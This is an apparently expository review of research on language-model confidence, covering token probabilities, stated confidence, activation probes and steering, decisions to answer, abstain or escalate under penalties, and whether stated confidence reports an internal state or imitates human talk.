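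Initial token-probability confidence predicted whether a model would change its answer, but so did whether the prompt showed the model that answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it and 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it. With its answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. The researchers recorded initial confidence before showing or hiding the answer, so initial confidence can't explain the difference. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it.

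The link between initial confidence and changes of mind is only a correlation, because the experiment varied the advice and the visibility of the answer, not the initial confidence. But it does show that the confidence relevant to a decision can differ from the confidence measured just before it. A model can recompute its confidence from the text in its context, including its own words.

### A state behind several signals

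The evidence for a causal role is stronger for internal states than for any of the four signals. The strongest evidence is that a direction built from confidence ratings also changes backtracking, which a state that affected only the ratings would not do. The first-phase results of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also suggest that stated confidence and token probabilities reflect different parts of what the model uses to decide whether to answer. Neither signal is better supported as the cause, and the more accurate one doesn't always better predict what the model will do.

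The evidence doesn't show that there is just one such state. If both signals were noisy measures of a single quantity, Gemma's activations should not have explained so much of the variation unique to each signal. Several partly separate states fit the results better, and different decisions may depend on them to different degrees.

A probe readout can be closer to a cause than the other signals, but only if changing the activations along the probe's direction also changes the model's behavior. In the Limpopo example, the probe gave 0.45 while the model stated 0.90. To test whether the 0.45 reflects doubt that the model acts on, researchers could shift the activations along that direction towards higher confidence, by no more than they naturally vary. If the model then checked its answer less often and was less likely to abstain, the probe would be measuring something the model uses. If only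 the probe's output changed, it would be measuring only a pattern that helps to predict errors.

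## Which signal governs what the model does

A credence should combine with the stakes to determine what to do, as in the umbrella example. Steering experiments show that internal states affect a model's choices, but they don't show that any confidence signal combines with the stakes in this way. To test whether a given signal does, researchers have to work out what the model would do if it acted on that signal, then compare this with what it does.

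### The rule for acting on a credence

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's credence in its answer is p, the expected score for answering is:

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer only if:

p ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3, 0.9 for a penalty of 9 and 0.99 for a penalty of 99. In the Limpopo example, some of the four signals are above 0.75 and others are below it.

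| Signal | Value | Expected score for answering | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.92 | +0.68 | Answer |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | +0.60 | Answer |
| Sampled-answer frequency | 0.61 | −0.56 | Abstain |
| Probe readout | 0.45 | −1.20 | Abstain |

The signals split this way for any penalty between about 1.6 and 9. The choice of signal matters only between 0.8 and 11.5, because all four favor answering below that range and abstaining above it.

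Abstaining can also have drawbacks, for instance if the person then has to ask someone else. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model loses C points for needlessly declining, the threshold falls to (λ − C)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 and C = 2, the threshold is 0.25, and all four signals favor answering. A model may therefore answer because it is confident or because it gives declining a large penalty, so we can infer its credence from its choices only if we know how it weighs the outcomes.

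### The commit-or-abstain study

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran compared how well confidence signals predict a model's later decision to answer or abstain with how well they predict whether its answer is correct. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, rated its confidence in the answer. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. Finally, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a fictitious user or abstain by saying "I don't know".

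Kumaran tested four models that answered without reasoning and four that reasoned first. For each signal he calculated the decision–truth gap, which is its AUROC for predicting abstention minus its AUROC for predicting correctness. The table gives both AUROCs for the models that didn't reason, on short factual questions with four options. Stated confidence here is a number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Stated confidence, correctness | Stated confidence, abstention | Token probability, correctness | Token probability, abstention |
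|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, from only eight models. The gap for token-probability confidence averaged +0.015 in the models that didn't reason, which is indistinguishable from zero.

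In GPT-4o, stated confidence and token probabilities predicted abstention equally well. The gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness was larger for stated confidence because it was worse at predicting correctness. A larger gap therefore doesn't mean that stated confidence predicts decisions better than token probabilities do.

### Why a gap isn't enough

Even a perfectly calibrated credence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness if the model uses a threshold to decide when to abstain. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in half of its answers and 0.5 in the other half, is right 90% and 50% of the time respectively, and abstains whenever its credence is 0.5. The credence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and half of those at 0.5 are right. This gap of 0.26 is as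 large as most of the gaps Kumaran found.

Kumaran recognized this problem and checked whether stated confidence reflects anything besides evidence about the answer. He used token-probability confidence as a stand-in for that evidence, fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from it, and kept the part the line didn't explain. He reasoned that if stated confidence were just a noisy report of the evidence, this remainder would be noise and predict nothing.

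For ratings in ten labeled classes, Kumaran removed token-probability confidence from stated confidence. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 across eight combinations of model and test, but it didn't predict correctness (0.49). When he instead removed stated confidence from token-probability confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). He concluded that stated confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

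The two remainders did not reliably differ in how well they predicted abstention (p = 0.23). Each signal therefore carries information about the decision that the other lacks, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also reports. They do differ clearly in what they indicate about correctness.

Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of a model's evidence, but this does not undermine the main result. If stated confidence had contained much accurate information that token probabilities missed, the part of it that token probabilities don't explain should have predicted correctness. Two other steps in the argument are weaker.

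In four of the eight combinations, the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, meaning it tended to be lower for right answers. Kumaran takes this reversal as strong evidence that the remainder does not track truth, but the subtraction itself can produce it. Token-probability confidence is higher for right answers, while stated confidence hardly differs between right and wrong ones. Subtracting a multiple of the token score can therefore leave a remainder that is lower for right answers, even if the model was no less confident in them.

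The prediction about noise also assumes that the noise affects the rating but not the later choice. In Kumaran's description of the noisy-report account, however, the model abstains whenever its noisy stated confidence falls below a threshold. Noise that lowered the rating would then also cause abstention, so the remainder would predict the decision. The result therefore shows that something other than accurate evidence affects both the rating and the decision, but this could still be an error in the model's estimate of whether it is right.

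### The decision inside Gemma

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options or its answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared later.

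The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01). This adds little evidence beyond the difference in accuracy, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The correctness probe was also weak, so it may have estimated its direction poorly.

The answers fell into two clusters along the decision direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma abstained. Kumaran describes this as a nearly categorical signal to commit or abstain. Part of the separation may come from the probe, since it was trained to separate the two groups.

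Kumaran then steered the model while it was deciding whether to answer or abstain. He built one direction from high and low stated confidence and another from high and low token-probability confidence, and removed from each what it shared with the other. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence raised its abstention rate. Pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering along the token-probability direction also changed the abstention rate. Both directions therefore correspond to internal states that affect the decision, though he compared the results with an unsteered model and not with steering along random directions of the same length. In Gemma 3, the two directions overlapped too much to separate.

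The evidence from reasoning models is less complete. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16, but token probabilities were available in only seven. In most of these, Kumaran read them after 95% of the reasoning, when the model had often settled on an answer, so they are a poor proxy for its evidence. The models also saw their own reasoning both when they rated the answer and when they decided whether to give it. A phrase such as "I'm not certain" in that reasoning could have lowered the rating and prompted abstention without any lasting internal state. Kumaran did not steer or probe the reasoning models.

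### A poor estimate or a working credence?

These results can be read as showing that stated confidence is a poor estimate of truth, or that it does what a credence should, because a credence guides action even when it is mistaken. Both readings can be true, since an overconfident doctor acts on her 90% confidence even though her patient would be wrong to rely on it.

The results clearly support the first reading for the models that didn't reason, where stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The second is harder to establish, because readiness to commit isn't the same as belief. If a familiar name makes a wrong answer seem right to a model, the model might rate that answer higher and be more willing to give it, as it would if it had a mistaken credence. But a model that had learned to give firm answers about geography and cautious ones about medicine could show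 the same pattern without any difference in how likely it took the answers to be. Kumaran's analysis can't separate these cases. He doesn't deny that stated confidence is a form of confidence, and calls it "behaviour-facing".

Changing the penalty for errors could help show whether a model weighs its credence against the stakes or has a fixed disposition to commit. A higher penalty gives no evidence about where the Limpopo ends, so the model's credence should stay the same. Its decision should change if it is weighing the stakes, but not if its disposition to commit is fixed. Kumaran's experiment had no penalties, so it couldn't test this.

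### Penalties that barely changed behavior

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, called RiskEval, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. The models could abstain or give an answer with a numerical confidence. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above a certain confidence threshold, which rises from 0.09 to 0.99 over these penalties. The prompt never mentioned this threshold.

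The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, as expected if it reports a credence. The table covers three models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, for penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divided each score by 1 + λ to average across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the threshold rule | Score with the model's decisions | Score with the rule applied |
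|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |

For the last column, the researchers applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence afterwards. The scores improved greatly, which they take to mean that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but didn't use it. On this test, however, most of the improvement comes from answering fewer questions. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, higher than any score in the table. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, applying the rule at every penalty raised GPT-5 mini's average score from 0.25 to 0.32. Some of that gain could also come from answering fewer questions at high penalties, even without knowing which answers were doubtful.

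Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule more often than the other two models, but this doesn't show that it made better use of its confidence. It often stated a confidence above the threshold, so the rule required an answer, which it would have given anyway.

Wang and colleagues note that a model's decisions may match an internal probability that differs from the one it states. But to justify answering at a penalty of 100, GPT-5 nano's internal probability would have to be at least 0.99 for answers where its stated confidence is about 0.5. It is more likely that the model's decisions weren't aimed at maximizing its score. Herrmann and Levinstein raised the same worry about rewarding models for honest credences.

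The prompt may also have encouraged the models to answer by asking for their "best answer". A second prompt told them to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the second prompt still asked for a best answer.

Other experiments show that models can adjust to a threshold. GPT-4o did so in the four-phase steering study, where the prompt gave the threshold as a percentage, so the model didn't have to work it out from the penalty. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Smolin and Wilder's tests even when given only penalties or bets, though it couldn't decline to answer. RiskEval therefore shows a failure in the models and prompts it tested, not a limit of language models in general.

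### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

Kumaran's results and RiskEval seem to conflict, since stated confidence predicted decisions well in one and the models ignored it in the other. They measure different things. A simple model of the decision separates them:

P(abstain) = σ(k(t − c))

Here c is the model's confidence, t is its indifference point, and k sets how sharply its behavior changes around t. AUROC measures whether the model abstains on the answers with the lowest c, but not whether t is at the right value for the penalty.

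Suppose a model states confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30 in five answers and withholds only the last, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 at every penalty. Withholding only that answer is right when the penalty is 1, but at a penalty of 3 the model should also withhold the answers at 0.70 and 0.60, and at a penalty of 9 the one at 0.85 too. Stated confidence therefore predicts which answers the model is most likely to withhold, but something else determines how many it withholds.

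The prompt can change the confidence threshold below which a model abstains, with little effect on how well its confidence predicts abstention. Kumaran's standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%. The numerical confidence ratings were the same in both cases, because Kumaran had collected them beforehand, and they predicted abstention almost equally well (AUROC 0.84 with the warning and 0.82 without).

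Lei and colleagues found that newer models also make worse decisions about whether to answer than their confidence would allow. UtilityBench contains 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Each question has its own penalty for error, which the researchers estimated from language models' judgments of which mistakes would do most harm. The tested models aren't told these penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 62% of the others. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and declined 92%, and it scored higher overall (0.82 against 0.73, where 1 is the best possible).

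The overall score depends on how the responses are ranked, and Lei and colleagues normally ranked them only by whether the model had answered or declined. On a subset of questions, they kept the same responses but ranked them by other signals. Stated confidence raised the score by 0.029 to 0.065 in all five models they tested, and token probabilities raised it by 0.011 to 0.068 in two small open models. Agreement among five samples added almost nothing, changing the score by between −0.015 and +0.002. So stated confidence and token probabilities contained information that the choice to answer or decline left out.

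More reasoning didn't reliably help. With reasoning turned on, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 answered 74% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 60%, but it declined only 58% of the questions it should have declined, down from 82%, and its overall score fell. Asking models to consider the possible harm before answering also had mixed results. Some of these failures may come from misjudging how bad an error would be rather than from ignoring confidence.

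### Agents that can ask for help

An agent, a model that takes actions as well as answering questions, can often hand a decision to a person instead of abstaining. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate to a person. To vary how confident the model should be, they included in the prompt a simple rule and how often it was right, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans.

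All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which they were equally likely to act or escalate varied widely. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 91% for GPT-5 nano. For Llama 3.3 70B, the fitted line put it above 100%, so the model would tend to escalate even at a stated accuracy of 100%. The researchers also estimated each model's implicit belief about its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without the accuracy figure. These estimates were largely unrelated to the thresholds. For example, Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were 97% accurate when given no figure, yet it was among the most cautious models.

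If acting wrongly is four times as bad as escalating, the confidence threshold for acting is 75%, as in the Limpopo example. The table shows how often two models made the right choice by this standard.

| Condition | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

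Qwen improved only when it was both given the costs and allowed to reason about them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained it on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt and calculated the expected cost. Afterwards it made almost no mistakes, even on a task that was not in its training data. When the prompt left out the accuracy, its score fell to about 84% because it made up a number to use in the calculation. The training had taught it to apply the threshold rule to a probability it was given, not to act on its own confidence.

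Training can also build in caution. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when penalties appear only in the prompt. It therefore trained models with a reward of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Models trained with higher penalties became more cautious, but models that each learned a single penalty did better than one model that had to adjust to the penalty in each prompt. A model trained on a fixed penalty can learn when to abstain without keeping its confidence separate from the stakes, whereas a credence should work with any penalty.

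Developers can also take the decision away from the model. In Liu, Jiao and colleagues' *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a separate controller decides whether an agent should act, gather more information or ask a person. The researchers left the agent unchanged and trained the controller on 3,115 outcomes from trying each permitted action at 1,036 decision points. Developers can instead let an agent act only when a confidence score passes a cutoff. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires a calibrated score, which is hard to get when agents use tools. In both cases, the developers choose which signal governs the action, so the agent's behavior is no longer evidence of what the model believes.

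## Does stated confidence report an internal state or imitate human talk?

A student who says she is 90% sure of an exam answer may be reporting how sure she feels. She may instead have reread her working and judged it sound, as a classmate could. Or she may say "90%" because people usually sound sure of answers they have just given. A language model's stated confidence could arise in the same three ways:

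- Readout: the model evaluates its answer internally, and the number reports that evaluation.
- Inference: the model works out the number from the visible text, such as the doubts in its written reasoning, as an outside reader could.
- Imitation: the model writes the number that people tend to give in similar contexts, whatever its own evaluation of the answer.

Researchers can test these hypotheses by changing the model's internal state, changing the text, or giving the text to another model.

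| Test | Readout | Inference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the internal evaluation but not the text | The number changes to match | The number stays the same | The number stays the same |
| Change the text but not the internal evaluation | The number stays the same | The number changes if the text gives different evidence | The number changes with cues such as topic and tone, even irrelevant ones |
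| Give the text to an equally capable model | It predicts errors less well | It predicts errors equally well | It gives similar numbers, right or wrong |

Real experiments are harder to interpret, because every number a model writes comes from its internal activity. Steering can change even an imitated number if it acts on the part of the network that produces the imitation. Changing the text also changes the activations. If the same model processes exactly the same text, it produces the same activations, so its only advantage over an outside reader is its own weights.

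### The calibrated imitator

Good calibration can't show whether a model's stated confidence reports an internal state, because the model could become well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, as Lin, Hilton and Evans warned in 2022.

Suppose a geographer answers 95% of questions about European rivers correctly and 60% of questions about African ones, and states those percentages as her confidence. A model trained on her answers could learn to write "95%" after questions about the Danube and "60%" after questions about the Limpopo. If it happens to make mistakes about as often as she does on each continent's rivers, its stated confidence will be well calibrated, even though it never evaluates its own answers.

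Extra training could reveal whether a model is imitating a person's stated confidence, because it changes the model's knowledge but not the person's. Suppose the model writes "60%" when answering questions about African rivers, as the person would, and training on the subject then raises its accuracy to 90%. If the model's stated confidence reports an internal state, it should rise, but if it imitates the person, it would stay at 60% unless the training also changed how the model talks about confidence.

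### When Gemma evaluates its answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues looked for an internal evaluation, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They collected the model's answers to trivia questions. Then, in a new prompt, they showed the model each question with its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning first.

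The model might work out its confidence on request, by looking back at the question and answer just before it writes the rating. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it later. To tell these apart, the researchers compared two places in the prompt, the newline directly after the answer and the final colon, after which the model writes its rating. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, and the request for a rating comes after the newline, so any evaluation at the newline can't be a response to the request.

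The first experiment used steering, with a confidence direction built from 25 answers with the highest rating and 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Pushing the newline's activations along this direction raised the rating, and pushing them the other way lowered it, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities of the answer's first token.

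Next they used patching, which restores part of a damaged computation. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and the rating dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the newline alone, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. They also tried the reverse, called ablation, leaving the answer intact and replacing the newline's activations with an average. This disrupted only some of the ratings.

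To test whether these results mean only that the newline stores the answer itself, Kumaran and colleagues swapped the newline's activations between questions. When a question with a high rating received activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell. The opposite swap raised the rating. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, so the newline carries information about confidence that transfers between questions.

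Finally, they blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from earlier ones. Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. In a shorter prompt, blocking its access to the newline changed about 21%. Blocking the newline's access to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect appeared in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

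In the full prompt, blocking the direct path from the newline to the colon had no effect, perhaps because information can travel through the more than one hundred tokens between them. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the main route to the rating, but not necessarily the only one. They found a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model, and in Gemma on math problems and multiple-choice questions.

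### What the stored evaluation contains

The stored evaluation contains more information than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the newline explained another 38 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, as in second-order theories of human confidence.

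But the extra 38 points are variance in the rating, not in correctness. Based on the later commit-or-abstain study, some of what Gemma stores may be a tendency to commit to its answer rather than abstain.

The experiments also can't show where the evaluation comes from. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that people name capital cities without hesitation but hedge about the winners of minor awards. After reading an answer, it could store something like "people are usually sure about this" and retrieve it when asked for a rating. Steering, patching and swapping could then produce the results Kumaran and colleagues found. Their evidence shows that the rating depends on a stored state, but the model may have learned what to store from human talk.

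It is also unclear whether the evaluation is specific to the model's own answer. Gemma read the answer in a prompt and might evaluate anyone's answer the same way. The failure of steering just before the answer suggests the rating depends little on the process that produced the answer. Researchers could test this by repeating the swaps with answers written by other models. If the same state controlled those ratings, that state would be an evaluation of a claim the model has read, which combines readout with inference.

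### Components that favor the model's own answer

An internal state can control a model's stated confidence and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with three billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. If the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed.

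In some cases the model had much less confidence in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. Zhao and colleagues traced this gap to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. Within each model, mostly the same components were responsible across different sets of questions.

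The researchers then tried other replacements with the Qwen model. For example, it had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. They replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", a plausible wrong answer, "priest", or an unrelated phrase, "board game". Before any replacement, the model's average preference for high numbers was about 10 points. Averaged over many questions, it fell by 8.5 points with correct answers, 7.7 with plausible wrong ones and 8.7 with unrelated phrases of similar length.

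Simple imitation doesn't explain this well. Nothing in the text marks "architect" as a better answer than "priest", so the model's number must depend partly on its own tendency to answer "architect". The number is therefore a readout of what the model is inclined to answer, not of whether that answer is right.

The result covers only part of the models' behavior, because Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were all different from those in the selected cases. The models may therefore have one mechanism that favors their own answers and another that responds to correct ones.

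Steering the first set of components improved calibration. On one set of questions, it cut the Llama model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.020. But lowering all the ratings could reduce ECE just as much without making them any better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Signs of imitation

People often state facts without hedging, so a model that imitated them would tend to report high confidence nearly all the time, as many small models do. Stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number, because it tended to write 5, the top of the scale, in every case.

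If the model accurately reads the same internal state each time, the format should affect its stated confidence less than if it imitates human talk. But a format can also distort an accurate reading, as a thermometer whose scale stops at 20 °C shows 20 on every hotter day. A preference for round numbers would also be ambiguous evidence, because people round accurate readings too.

Researchers can look for imitation more directly in training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, used models whose training text is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the model's reply. They estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in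 a similar direction to training on the model's own response.

Every document about the content was compared with every document about confidence to see which had more influence. The ratio is the number of comparisons the content documents won divided by the number the confidence documents won. A ratio below 1 means that general talk about confidence had more influence.

| Model | Ratio | Ratio without the stated number |
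|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the largest model may be mimicking the language of certainty. The last column weakens this reading, because the ratios hardly change when the model's stated number is left out. The researchers take this as a sign that their method is robust, but it also means that the ratios explain little about why the model wrote 0.9 and not 0.5. They may mostly reflect how the model learned to handle such requests. Besides, even a model that reports an internal state has to learn the language of confidence from somewhere.

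### Another model reads the reasoning

Models that reason before answering may be more likely to infer their confidence from the text. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. The researchers lengthened the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped early.

Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, this rose to 0.80. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the gain, because on factual questions 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%.

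Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which listed the answers DeepSeek had considered and predicted which one it would choose. They measured how evenly GPT-4o mini spread its probability over these answers, taking a more even spread to mean more uncertainty. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek has no direct access to its uncertainty and has to bring it out by writing down alternatives.

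The experiment supports inference but doesn't rule out readout. The prompt told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so its reasoning contained remarks such as "My confidence is high". If an internal state produced those remarks, GPT-4o mini was reading DeepSeek's own report of that state. Giving GPT-4o mini the reasoning without those remarks would show how much it depended on them.

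The two scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ordered the questions differently despite their similar AUROCs. The other model may not have had access to everything that determined DeepSeek's number.

Information about DeepSeek's uncertainty was also present in its weights before it wrote any reasoning. When Podolak and Verma sampled ten short answers to each question without reasoning, the spread of those answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.88. The answers varied more on questions the model was likely to get wrong, but the confidence it stated without reasoning barely reflected this.

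Kumaran and colleagues found signs of both readout and inference in another reasoning model, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small. Patching and swapping at the newline changed its ratings, as in Gemma, but ablating the newline had no effect. Information about the coming rating grew during the reasoning and was strongest at the last reasoning token, so the model could apparently use its written reasoning when the stored evaluation was missing.

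### Training a model to state its success rate

If a model has useful information about its errors but doesn't report it, training might teach it to do so. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B and published his plan and criteria for success in advance. Before training, the model gave close to maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on its activations reached 0.837.

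The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then trained it to state a confidence that depended on how many of its ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He calls this signal self-consistency, but it measures how often the answers were right, not how often they agreed. If the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, the target was 5%.

The original plan failed. It used only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. Most of these questions had a target of 95%, so the model had little reason to learn when to state lower confidence. The AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points. Under the rules Cacioli had set in advance, these results meant he should stop.

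He then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. When he trained with the same targets assigned to questions at random, it was 0.501, so practice at writing confidence numbers can't explain the improvement. The model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points, so training had changed the model's answers as well as its confidence reports.

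Cacioli describes the result as recovering about three quarters of the information in the ten samples. The number of correct samples had an AUROC of 0.999, but counting them requires the answer key, so no confidence signal could be expected to match that figure.

The improved reports may still not be readouts. On 85% of the training questions, the model had been right every time or wrong every time. It could therefore have learned which kinds of questions it usually gets wrong, such as those about obscure people, and based its confidence on that instead of on an evaluation of its answer. It would then resemble the calibrated imitator, but would imitate its own past record instead of a person's. On a multiple-choice test outside the training, the AUROC was only 0.616, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to trivia. Swapping activations between questions, as Kumaran and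 colleagues did, could show whether the new reports depend on a stored evaluation.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

If a model's stated confidence reports an internal state, the model could be better than other models at predicting its own errors. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B had no such advantage over Qwen2.5 72B when both models saw only the question. When both could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

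Xiao and colleagues also found that the wording of a response helps predict whether it is right. A predictor did better with the full response than with the chosen option's letter alone. A model that infers its confidence from its own text can use the same clues as any other reader. These tests mostly used the probability of "yes" rather than a stated number.

A model has some private information that it could report. On factual questions, the small advantage Ashuach and colleagues found for a model's own activations was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. We might see this pattern if the advantage reflected whether the model had recalled the fact. But they used probes, so their result doesn't show that the model uses this information when it states its confidence.

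*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives stronger evidence of self-knowledge, though it studies explanations rather than confidence. A model's explanations of its own behavior helped predict that behavior better than explanations from other model families did, even when those other models were stronger. Some models might have this advantage because they can see their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer.

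Even this doesn't require introspection. The same weights produce both the behavior and the explanation, so a bias towards certain answers could shape both. Similarly, two answers from one person tend to resemble each other more than answers from two people do, whether or not that person is good at introspection.

### Which explanation fits which models

The best explanation for the stated confidence of models with about three or four billion parameters is that they have a habit of stating high confidence, and that their reports also partly reflect how strongly they prefer their own answers. The habit may come from imitating people or from later training, which can also raise confidence. The reports are poor even though the models' activations contain much more information about correctness than the reports do.

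The evidence that stated confidence reports an internal state is strongest for Gemma 3 27B when the model answers without reasoning. Its confidence rating depends on an evaluation it forms before being asked for a rating. That evaluation may draw on patterns learned from human talk, and it may apply equally to answers the model didn't write. Reporting an internal state and imitating human talk are compatible in this case, because the first concerns where the number comes from when the model writes it and the second concerns how the model learned to produce it.

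Reasoning models seem to arrive at their stated confidence partly by reading an internal state and partly by inferring confidence from their written reasoning. In DeepSeek R1, most of the useful information in the stated number appears only after the model has written its reasoning, and another model can recover much of that information from the text. Magistral Small can use either a stored evaluation or the written reasoning.

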